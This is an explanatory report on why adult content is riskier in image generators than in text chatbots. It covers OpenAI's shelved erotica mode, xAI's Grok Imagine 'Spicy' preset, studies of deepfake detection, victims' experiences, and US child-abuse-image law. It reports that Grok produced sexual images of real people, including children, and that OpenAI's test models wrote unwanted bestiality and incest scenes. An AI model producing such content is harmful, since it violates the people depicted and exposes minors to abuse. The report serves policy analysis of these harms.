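# Why adult content is riskier to unlock in image generators than in text models

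## What OpenAI and xAI set out to unlock

An adult mode is a setting that lets a general AI product produce sexual content for users it takes to be adults. A company that builds one must decide which media to allow as well as which users. It can permit erotica, which here means sexual writing by a chatbot, or sexual pictures and video from an image generator, or both. An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures or video from a written instruction, an uploaded picture, or both.

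In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an explicit mode for images and video to its Grok product. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced plans to offer erotica to verified adults. It later limited the plan to text, then shelved it in March 2026 without releasing anything. In the meantime, people had used Grok to fabricate sexual images of real people, including children, and xAI had drawn condemnation around the world, according to AFP's report in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

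Demand explains why either company would unlock adult content. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, cited an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market once dominated by the subscription site OnlyFans, up from 1.5% a year earlier. About one in five American adults has chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partnership, according to a Brigham Young University institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Both figures are loose measures of demand, and neither shows whether people prefer text or images.

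### How a chatbot writes and how an image generator draws

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Each prediction also takes into account the part of the answer that the model has already produced.

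A text model can refuse a request without any extra component, because a refusal is also text. Developers train the model on examples and ratings until a polite "no" becomes the likely response to a forbidden request. Because the model writes word by word, it can also stop or change direction when a story that began innocently moves toward forbidden content. Training makes these responses more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

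Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, each bringing the whole image closer to matching the written instruction. Some newer generators build the picture patch by patch instead, which is closer to how a chatbot builds a sentence. If the user supplies a photograph, the model can start from that and keep whatever the instruction doesn't change, such as the face, the hair and the room behind. In video, successive frames must also be consistent with each other.

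A model that only makes pictures can't decline a request in words, so it draws something whatever the instruction. Safeguards have to come from a chatbot that decides whether to pass the request to the generator, from a filter, or from gaps in what the generator learned to draw.

An image generator also has to give every figure a face and a body of some apparent age, even if the user didn't mention age. A story can leave a character's age or appearance for the reader to imagine or ignore.

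### Where a company can permit or block sexual content

The outermost layer is written policy. OpenAI has usage policies, which bind its customers, and the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *Usage policies* (2025), in force since October 29, 2025, forbids "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". The latter includes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or synthetic nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. OpenAI also bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexually explicit depictions of a person under 18, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and forbids using its services to expose minors to sexual content.

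A policy alone doesn't stop anyone, so the other layers are technical. Before training, a developer can remove material from the data. OpenAI (2025), outlining its safeguards as of that October, said it filters CSAM from its training data and reports users who try to upload it. A developer could go further and remove all nudity, but this would make the model somewhat worse at anatomy. The next layer is the training that shapes a model's behaviour, during which a chatbot learns to decline requests.

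Filters form a layer around the finished model. An input filter checks the request before the model generates anything, and an output filter checks the text or picture before the user sees it. OpenAI made a small addition to this layer in November 2026, when it announced a new classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) for detecting CSAM in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, the classifier looks for visual signs of abuse in images that no one has seen before, and gives each a score for human reviewers. In early tests with partner organisations, it caught the same number of abusive images while flagging 48% fewer images overall, presumably compared with the partners' existing tools. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to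 be CSAM, and reviewers had far fewer innocent pictures to look through. OpenAI also began to show a warning to ChatGPT users who ask for such material, and to suspend their accounts for 24 hours.

The last layer is the age gate. Instead of checking everyone's documents, OpenAI chose age prediction, which uses an account's behaviour to estimate whether its user is a minor. The company told Nolan that when the system isn't confident about a user's age, ChatGPT defaults to the under-18 experience, and adults get ways to prove their age. One is to submit a selfie through the identity service Persona, according to LexisNexis's coverage of the rollout.

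A company can't enable an adult mode by changing only one of these layers. To offer erotica, it has to rewrite the policy, retrain the chatbot to write what it was trained to refuse, loosen the filters that would block the result, and rely more on the age gate. An image filter that enforces a total ban on nudity only has to detect nudity, but if the product allows some, the filter also has to identify the person shown and estimate how old they look, which is much harder. A text filter still has to distinguish stories about adults from stories about minors, but it doesn't have to recognise a face.

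### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI distinguished between written and visual adult content before it had a product offering either. The first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, barred responses containing NSFW ("not safe for work") content, but in a note beside the rule OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content "in age-appropriate contexts". When commentators took this as a sign that pornography was coming, a spokesperson told Quartz that OpenAI had no intention of creating AI-generated pornography and called deepfakes (synthetic pictures or recordings of real people) unacceptable.

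OpenAI changed its rule on sexual content in a revision of its Model Spec on February 12, 2025. Its announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), presented the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom and did not mention erotica. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quoted the Spec's new wording: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited."

Content outside the prohibition in that sentence was still subject to limits, because "prohibited" was only one of three categories. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes all three. Prohibited content covers only sexual content involving minors, which no context makes acceptable. Restricted content includes material such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data. Sensitive content includes erotica and gore, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts. The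 usage policies and a general duty to comply with the law also apply to all three categories.

The Spec also lets the model transform sensitive content that a user supplies, even where it might not write such content from scratch, unless it is sexual content involving minors. With text, this means something like translating or summarising a passage, and translating an erotic story the user already has seems to do little harm. With images, the nearest equivalent is editing a photograph, and the person in it may not have consented. OpenAI's ban on non-consensual intimate content would rule out the worst uses, but a rule written for text can still permit something quite different when a company applies it to images.

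The new wording had little effect for eight months. Then in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that "erotica for verified adults" would arrive in December, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reported. He said that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for the many users without such problems. After a backlash, he called erotica only one example of giving adults more freedom and said OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The company told Nolan that it was building on the Model Spec and would keep its boundaries against harmful uses such as deepfakes.

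Altman had given his employees no warning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that the news site The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The post went up hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside wellbeing advisers, who later opposed the plan.

OpenAI did not launch the adult mode in December 2025. That month, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, which cites earlier reporting by TechCrunch. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave the first quarter as the new target for the adult mode as well. The company was still testing its age-prediction model and wanted to make it more accurate first, according to WDBO's *ChatGPT’s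 ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in 2026*. OpenAI released age prediction worldwide in January. In February, Android Authority found traces of a feature called "Naughty chats", according to its March article *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026).

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to free people for work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", including intelligence, personality and personalisation. The spokesperson added that "getting the experience right will take more time". Android Authority took this to mean that the team had hit no particular roadblock, but The Decoder reported that the company also acknowledged internal concerns and technical challenges.

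The *Wall Street Journal* published the clearest description of the product that same month. Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, said users would have been able to hold lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not to generate explicit images, audio or video. A spokeswoman called the result "smut rather than pornography", a phrase that Futurism also picked up, with a comparison to romance novels. The distinction is mostly between written material and other media. Concern about deepfakes may be why OpenAI drew the line there, since it promised to keep them out when it discussed looser rules for text in 2024 and again in 2025.

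OpenAI limited the project to text, but The Decoder reported that the company was still struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenes and sexual content about children.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI put its plan on hold indefinitely on March 26, 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company confirmed this to the *Financial Times*, which broke the story and gave the project's internal name as "Citron mode". OpenAI told the newspaper that, before it decided on any such product, it wanted long-term studies of how explicit chats and emotional attachment to a chatbot affect people.

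People who spoke to the *Financial Times* gave other reasons, which other outlets relayed. Sriram, for Reuters, reported that OpenAI was looking to focus on its core products and that employees and investors worried about the effect of sexualised AI content on society. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the most detail on the engineering. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than they expected to make those models produce it reliably. When they trained on datasets that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest, which the engineers had trouble filtering out. So part of the problem was separating the wanted material from the unwanted, even in text, where the model itself can refuse.

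In the same account, investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Some staff couldn't reconcile the work with the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, had spoken out against the mode. The advisers' warnings about dependence and the errors in age prediction also counted against it. OpenAI was cutting back elsewhere too, and shut down its Sora video app within days of the hold.

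Another reason for the hold, according to Axios, was that investors were alarmed by Grok, which had generated child sexual abuse material and could still be used to make non-consensual sexualised images after xAI issued a fix. If that is right, the failures of an image product contributed to the hold on a text product that could not have produced any of those images, so the hold should not be read as OpenAI's considered verdict on erotica. One reason OpenAI gave in March does concern text. It wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before deciding. Another reason it gave, unrelated to either medium, was that it had higher priorities. The reported reasons are mixed and come mostly from unnamed people.

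*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported in September that OpenAI's adult mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. No news up to December points to a change. Pressure on the company has, if anything, grown. In October, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI over harm to users, including teenagers, The Indian Express reported. The Model Spec of February 2025 allowed erotica in some contexts, but the adult mode that was to deliver it never shipped.

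### Grok Imagine and its Spicy mode

xAI went about things in nearly the reverse order, with the product first and the explanations later. Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, appeared in early August 2025 with a preset named "Spicy". An xAI employee, Mati Roy, wrote on X that the mode "can do nudity" and that the generator would make photorealistic videos of people, and then deleted both posts; PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* preserved them. Photorealism here means that a viewer could take the picture for a photograph. The videos came with sound.

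A preset changes what the user has to do. Someone who wants erotica from a chatbot has to ask for it and usually keep the conversation going. With Spicy, the user picked an option and the product supplied what Grok itself described as "provocative elements". One early user reported that choosing Spicy was enough to undress an AI-generated model.

Grok Imagine had limits, though PetaPixel could not establish exactly which ones. Early users found nudity in video slightly tricky to get, but possible. The tool generally let people depict real people, including celebrities, with some puzzling exceptions. For instance, it would not generate an image of President Trump pregnant. An explicit setting, photorealistic output and permission to depict real people would each be manageable on its own, but xAI released all three together.

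Two other abilities mattered as much as the preset. Users could have Grok edit existing photographs, and on X, the social network that Musk also controls, they could do it publicly by tagging Grok in a post. Shrivastava links this practice to the wave of "digital undressing" that spread on the platform around the start of 2026. Users no longer needed one tool to alter a stranger's photograph and a separate site to publish it.

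xAI had opened up sexual chat as well. By the time of Altman's announcement Grok already had a "companion mode" with a highly sexualised anime character called Ani, as Nolan noted. So the company offered both media, and the worldwide condemnation came over the pictures. That is suggestive, but not much more than that, because a picture posted on X is visible to everybody and whatever goes wrong in a private conversation may never come to light.

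OpenAI and xAI had an earlier case to learn from in Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them. It allowed adult content from early on and let users decide what they would see. Fortune (2025) reported that the site added measures in 2024 to detect and remove sexual images of children, but remained a hub for AI pornography, including fake pictures of celebrities. In 2025, under pressure from credit card processors and a new US law, it blocked users from making deepfakes of real people, and engagement dropped. Civitai thus tightened its initially broad rules only after abuse had appeared, and some of its users seem to have come for the deepfakes it later blocked.

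The products differ as follows in what they would let a user do.

| | OpenAI's adult mode (planned, never released) | Grok Imagine with Spicy (from August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual writing | Yes; this was the whole offer | Not its purpose; xAI offers sexualised chat through Grok's companions |
| Sexual pictures | No | Yes, including photorealistic people |
| Video and sound | No | Yes |
| Real people | Usage policies forbid non-consensual intimate content | Generally able to depict them, with unclear limits |
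| Editing a photograph | No explicit images of any kind | Yes, as users later did on X |
| Where the result appears | In the user's own chat | In the app, and later in public on X |

OpenAI and xAI both meant to let adults get sexual content on request. The risk of allowing this in each medium depends on who can be hurt, how badly, how often, and whether anyone can undo the harm. With written erotica, the first concern is the user, who may be younger than the system estimates or unhealthily attached to the chatbot. With images, the first concern may be the person pictured, who may never have used the product and may learn about the image from a friend.

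## Checking whether the output can depict a real person

A woman whose face appears in a generated sexual picture has to deal with how people who know her react to it, and she may never learn who made it or how far it has spread. The first check on an adult mode is therefore whether its output can depict a real person, and how much that matters for images and for text.

Most of the harm a picture can do comes from three properties, and a picture can have one without the others: likeness, photorealism, and how easily people can copy and share it. Likeness is a person's recognisable appearance, which a caricature can have without fooling anybody. Photorealism lets a picture pass as a record of something that happened, even if the person in it doesn't exist.

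A written scene about a named woman identifies her only through her name and whatever facts the writer adds, such as her job or her street. Other people may share the name, and if someone deletes it, the scene may no longer be about anyone in particular. A picture can identify her without a caption, because her brother would recognize her in it, and so might someone who first met her a year later.

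People also treat images and text differently as evidence. They trust photographs because, for most of photography's history, a camera had to be in front of whatever a photograph showed. Even a vivid story reads as something somebody wrote, and a reader who takes it for fact is trusting the writer. Forged messages and diary entries are exceptions because they look like records.

Images and text differ least in how easily they can be copied. Anyone can paste a story into a group chat as quickly as a picture, but people have to read the story, whereas they can understand the picture at a glance, whatever language they speak. Copying matters in both cases because the victim can't recall the copies.

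### Can people tell a generated person from a photograph?

Recent experiments have produced sharply different results on how well people can tell AI-generated images from real ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, reported some of the best human performance. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults sorted portraits into real and AI-generated with 85.2% accuracy. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT's GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), apparently drawing on the same experiment, puts accuracy at 80.4% for the ChatGPT portraits and 88.9% for Imagen's. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or some 24 points between ages 20 and 60.

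Newer generators don't always fool people more often than older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, two groups correctly judged 75% and 82% of single images when real photographs were mixed with GPT-5 faces. They judged only 57% and 58% correctly when the generated faces came from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. The researchers think the newer systems' faces are easier to spot because they look overly polished and idealised. A painting-like appearance and odd texture were likewise among the clues Kim and Kim's participants mentioned most.

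Other researchers have found that people perform close to chance when telling AI-generated images from real photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 users, who averaged 54% on pictures he had chosen to be difficult. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed 110 people a mix of real and invented faces. The participants scored 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

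Kramer's team, like Kim and Kim, took images from ChatGPT with GPT-4o, so the choice of product can't explain the gap between 43% and 80%. Image processing may explain some of it. Kramer's team matched the colour, brightness and blur of each generated face to those of a real photograph, which could have removed the polish that viewers elsewhere noticed. If so, the high scores depend partly on ChatGPT's polished style, which developers have a commercial reason to make more natural.

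Most of these faces belonged to no real person, though, and the victim of an intimate image usually has friends who know what she looks like. Kramer and colleagues used pictures of 100 celebrities to test whether knowing a face helps people spot a fake. ChatGPT made a new picture of each celebrity from an uploaded photograph, and 115 viewers, who saw the celebrity's name beside each image, tried to tell the generated pictures from real ones. They were right 52% of the time, statistically no better than chance, and took roughly two thirds of the generated pictures for photographs. Viewers who knew a face well were better at recognising real photographs of it but slightly worse at catching generated ones, apparently because familiarity makes people accept a good likeness.

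In a further experiment, 127 viewers saw each picture between two labelled photographs of the same celebrity, and accuracy rose to 58%. Comparison photographs therefore help only a little when the person is famous and has thousands of published photographs.

Results for video are similar. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed silent five-second clips of people speaking in public to an estimated 118 viewers, mostly students at technical universities. The viewers recognised 52.6% of the generated clips as fake. They recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine, but the researchers had made those from written descriptions alone. For three other generators, the researchers also tried starting from a frame of real footage, a test directly relevant to uploads. Detection fell from 45% to 25% with one generator and from 52% to 34% with another, but the third showed no such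 drop. Viewers also called 24% of the genuine clips fake, so a detection rate of 25% means they could barely tell the generated clips from real ones. Each of these figures rests on only around 100 to 130 answers and is therefore approximate.

There is less evidence about bodies than about faces. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) covers full-length figures and groups as well as portraits. After the researchers left out the most obvious cases, 37,568 participants in the main phase correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. Pictures other than portraits were harder to generate without visible mistakes, and viewers recognized one full-body image as AI-generated 99% of the time. But the generators date from 2024 or earlier, and none of these experiments tested sexual images. An edited photograph can also keep part of the real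 body or room.

Even the encouraging figures leave a problem for the person in the picture. If viewers misjudge 15% of generated portraits, seven or eight of 50 colleagues who see one may take it for real. People in the experiments also knew that some of the pictures were fake and were looking for signs of it, which someone scrolling through a group chat usually isn't doing.

### What happens to the people depicted

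Nobody has a good estimate of how many people experience sexualised deepfake abuse, which means making or sharing a fabricated sexual image of someone without consent, or threatening to. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which between 1.8% and 14.1% of adults reported experiencing it. Figures for young people vary even more. In one American survey, 6% of people aged 13 to 20 reported it, while in another survey, 36.3% of those aged 13 to 17 said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them.

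Differences in method account for some of this spread. According to the review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, researchers often count deepfakes together with photoshopped pictures and leaked real ones. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey of several countries, also notes that there is little research on people making such images, as opposed to sharing them. Surveys also can only count people who have found out that such images of them exist.

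*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for generating images of particular people, most of them on Civitai. Together, the models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined in detail, 96% were built to depict women. Some of the women were celebrities, and others were Instagram users without a significant following. Many of the models appeared to be intended for sexual images.

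The most useful source on the effects on victims is Flynn and colleagues' interviews with 15 victims and 10 perpetrators, conducted in Australia in June 2024. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame and heavy drinking. Several stopped posting photographs or withdrew from social life. Some worried about background checks by employers, and one woman feared that a picture might surface in 20 years. They could never confirm that every copy was gone, and some didn't know whether the picture had circulated at all. The sample is too small to show how common or severe such effects are, but the interviews do show how the harm comes about.

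Some of the harm plainly depends on viewers believing the picture. One woman found fabricated images of herself on a fake OnlyFans page, which her manager followed. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side job. Another woman received fabricated images from the man responsible, who insisted that they showed her and that nobody else would know otherwise. She knew they didn't show her, but she couldn't see how she would prove it to a police officer. The researchers consider this burden specific to synthetic images, since victims of leaked photographs don't have to prove that a picture is fake.

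Other effects occur even when nobody is fooled. One woman who knew the pictures were fabricated still described feeling violated and exposed when she saw them. A threat to make or share an image was also enough to keep people anxious. So likeness alone may be enough to make someone feel violated, while photorealism adds reputational damage and the burden of proving the image is fake. The researchers didn't interview anyone who had been the subject of a sexual story, so the comparison with text rests on argument.

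### The same request about three people

When an adult asks an AI product for a sexual scene featuring one other adult, the product can respond with a story or a photorealistic picture. The person in the scene might be invented, famous, or one of the user's university classmates.

If the person is invented, neither a story nor a picture has a victim outside the conversation. The picture shows a face the generator assembled from what it learned. That face might resemble somebody by chance, but nothing connects it to that person's name or friends. Making sure the picture shows someone who is clearly an adult is a separate difficulty.

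A sexual story about a celebrity is a kind of fan fiction. She may find it degrading, and people can use it to harass her, but few readers would take it for a report of something she did. An image generator, however, may have learned her face from captioned photographs. Millions of people can recognise her in the resulting picture, and on Kramer's evidence, knowing her face won't help them spot the fake. She at least has a public platform where she can deny it, and journalists might check.

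A chatbot's training data probably contains nothing about a user's classmate, so he must supply her name and any details, and the result is a scene about a stranger with some of her characteristics. It can still frighten or humiliate her if he sends it to her or shares it with others. An image generator given only her name would likewise draw a woman who doesn't look like her. But if the product accepts a photograph, the picture will have her face. She has no publicist to respond for her, as a celebrity might, and everyone in the seminar will recognize her.

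Once the user can upload a photograph, the classmate goes from being the hardest of the three to depict to perhaps the most exposed.

### Why editing an upload is the worst case

An uploaded photograph supplies the likeness, so the generator doesn't need to have learned who the person is and the user doesn't need to describe her. It can also supply much of the realism, since an edit can keep most of the original. The results from Kramer and from Shykula suggest that pictures and clips built on a real photograph can be very hard to detect, although neither team tested the kind of edit discussed here.

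An uploaded photo can't show whether the person in it consents to a nude version. A woman might upload her own holiday picture and ask for one, and her former boyfriend might upload the same file with the same words. The product would receive identical inputs, but his request would produce non-consensual intimate imagery. A user can claim to be the person shown or to have her permission, but anyone can type that. Even clear evidence that she posed willingly for the original doesn't show that she agreed to a nude version.

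A company can accept this uncertainty for most edits. If someone brightens a friend's portrait without asking, the friend loses little. But if the company guesses wrong about a sexual edit, nearly all the harm falls on the person shown, who isn't there to correct the mistake.

A story about a named person doesn't show consent either, so the argument has some force against text. It has less force there because a text product can refuse to write sexual content about anyone who seems to be real and still offer nearly everything that readers of erotica want. An image-editing tool would have little left to edit if it refused to work on pictures of real people.

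Uploads also put more people at risk. A nude can leak only if someone took it, so people could at least reduce their risk by not taking one. Flynn and colleagues point out that a fabricated nude can be made from any ordinary photograph, and mention cases in which people used class photographs and yearbooks to target students and teachers. Blocking uploads would close this route, but it would not protect celebrities whose faces the generator can already reproduce.

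### Stories, labels and invented adults

Sexual writing about real people does harm too. A man can send a woman explicit stories about herself, post a false account of her sex life, or threaten to show it to her employer, and a chatbot would save him most of the writing. Forged messages make it especially hard to draw a sharp line between text and images, because they pass as a record much as a photograph does. Kim and Kim cite research across several countries in which generated text, like generated pictures, was often nearly indistinguishable from human work.

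This objection means that a text-only mode can't be assumed safe for third parties, and it still needs a rule against sexual content about identifiable people. But AI adds less to written abuse than to visual abuse, because anyone who could write could already write such a story. Flynn and colleagues note that faking a convincing picture used to take several source images, specialist software and considerable skill, whereas current tools need one photograph and a few minutes. Some of the perpetrators they interviewed had started making such images out of curiosity, and one was surprised at how easy it was. It seems unlikely that all of them would have learned to do it by hand.

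A realistic picture can give a blackmailer more leverage than a written story, because the victim may have to persuade people that the picture is fake, whereas the blackmailer would have to persuade them that the story is true. In August 2025, a coalition of 16 advocacy groups cited extortion among the dangers when it asked US regulators to investigate Grok Imagine's Spicy mode, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*.

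Labelling a picture as AI-generated is only a partial defence, because a fake can influence people even when they've been told it's fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 75 people watched a deepfake bearing on a man's guilt after a specific warning that it was fake, and 100 others watched a control video with no information about his guilt. The warned group still leaned towards thinking him guilty, with an average rating close to "maybe yes", while the control group averaged near "impossible to say". Labels are worth having, though, since *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that a warning made viewers rate a video as more likely to be fake and less reliable.

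Neither experiment involved sexual images, so the findings about belief in a crime may not apply to belief in a nude. A label also addresses only photorealism and leaves the likeness unchanged. A watermark would not have eased the violation felt by the woman who already knew the pictures of her were false, though it might have spared her some of the work of proving that to other people.

The defence based on invented adults is much stronger. Adults may want sexual pictures of people who don't exist, for private enjoyment or to illustrate a story, and the objections so far about likeness and consent don't apply to those pictures. A company that refuses all explicit images to protect real people also blocks this use, and should admit that this is a loss. But this defence doesn't justify a product like Grok Imagine as xAI released it, because it generally let people depict celebrities. To serve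 only the harmless requests, a generator has to detect when a user wants a picture of a real person. It can check for a famous name or an uploaded face, but not for whether a written description happens to fit a classmate. A picture made from a description alone is unlikely to look much like her, though.

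## Checking what the law forbids in each medium

Most democracies largely leave alone sexual content about invented adults, in stories and pictures alike. They are much stricter when the content concerns a child, or a real adult who didn't agree to it, and here the medium often matters. Text can still be illegal, however. American prosecutors have won convictions over stories without pictures, and in Canada and Australia a story can count as child abuse material.

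### The American definition of child pornography

Federal statutes still use the older term "child pornography". Section 2256 of Title 18 (*Definitions for chapter*) limits the term to a "visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct, so a written story doesn't meet the federal definition, however explicit it is.

A picture meets the definition if a real minor took part in making it. A digital image also meets it if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor engaged in the conduct, but this test excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The definition also covers morphed images, which are pictures created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct. Prosecutors don't have to prove the minor's identity.

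Sexual edits of an uploaded photograph of a child fall under the rule on morphed images. The rule on realistic images poses a different problem for an adult mode because it depends on what a viewer would conclude. A user can ask for a woman of 25 and get a picture of someone who looks 15. In a story, the stated age usually determines whether a character counts as a minor.

### Ashcroft and the child who doesn't exist

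In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if no real child took part. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court's reasoning started from two kinds of sexual material that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech doesn't protect.

To prove that a work is obscene under *Miller v. California* (1973), prosecutors must show that, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban pornography made with real children even when it isn't obscene, because making it involves abusing a child and circulating it prolongs the harm.

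The 1996 ban covered pictures even if they were not obscene and no child had been abused to make them. The justices noted that it could apply to acclaimed films in which adult actors played teenagers.

The government also defended the ban by arguing that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images would encourage paedophiles, and that they would help sustain the market for real abuse material. The Court found the link to actual abuse too remote, and thought makers of real material would switch to virtual images if buyers treated the two as interchangeable. When the government warned that realistic fakes would make it hard to prove that any picture showed a real child, the Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

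This last exchange is now the most dated. In 2002 few computer images could pass for photographs, and prosecutors could usually tell which pictures showed real children. However, the ruling did not extend the same protection to morphed images. The challengers hadn't contested that part of the law, and the Court observed that such pictures involve the interests of real children.

Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including a drawing or cartoon, if it shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. The minor doesn't have to exist. Congress also narrowed the general definition of child pornography from images that "appear to be" of a minor to images "indistinguishable" from those of a minor. Section 2252A gives many defendants a defence if no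 actual minor took part in making the picture, but not for morphed images. Section 1466A is therefore the more natural charge when the child in a generated image doesn't exist.

Courts have applied it to images that are clearly not photographs. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the defendant argued that his conviction for receiving anime images was unconstitutional because they showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images of children, real or fictional. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, which they said rested on a hand-drawn cartoon (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

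### The Anderegg ruling

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had to decide how these rules apply to AI pictures kept at home. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual pictures of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing the pictures, and with transferring them to a minor. They concede that the pictures show no actual child.

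In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) upheld a lower court's dismissal of the possession charge, but the other three charges stand. The opinion (full text in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026) relies on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish a person merely for having obscene material at home.

The government's best precedent for avoiding *Stanley* was *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), in which the Supreme Court let states ban home possession of pornography made with real children. The appeals court found that *Osborne* depends on protecting the children in the pictures, and Anderegg's pictures contained no real children. The government then argued that the ban would prevent grooming, avoid normalising abuse, shrink the market for real material and make real cases easier to prove. The appeals court said that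 the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002 and that lower courts must follow that decision.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, cited in El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, noted that the ruling protects possessing AI-generated CSAM at home but not producing it, downloading it from someone else or taking it out of the house.

It also offers little to a company. Anderegg ran the generator himself, whereas a hosted product like Grok makes each picture on a company's servers and sends it to the user across a network. That looks much more like production and distribution than private possession. The company would still have a defence if it didn't know what its system had made, because the statute punishes people who act "knowingly". But that defence weakens once the company has received reports or its own filters have flagged the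 pictures.

Lee and one colleague wrote a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If generators learn from such material, demand for AI images might increase demand for real CSAM, which was the concern in *Osborne*. The record in this case contained too little evidence for them to decide the question.

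No further appeal has come to light. The government ordinarily gets 90 days to petition the Supreme Court, and that period ended in late November unless it obtained an extension or sought a rehearing. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) joins the judges in asking the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

### Stories and obscenity

No federal statute specifically covers sexual writing about minors, but such writing can still be prosecuted as obscenity. The *Miller* test applies to works that describe sexual conduct as well as to works that depict it. In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court confirmed that a book with no pictures can be obscene. The general obscenity offences in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* include transporting obscene matter for sale and transferring it to minors. Another, section 1462, expressly covers obscene writing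 sent through an interactive computer service.

Prosecutors have seldom used these laws against text alone. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of Dwight Whorley, which rested partly on emails containing written descriptions of child sexual abuse. The same year Karen Fletcher, who ran a subscription website of stories about such abuse in Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty and received probation with home detention. Frank McCoy, who had put similar stories online, was sentenced to 18 months in prison, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld his conviction in 2015.

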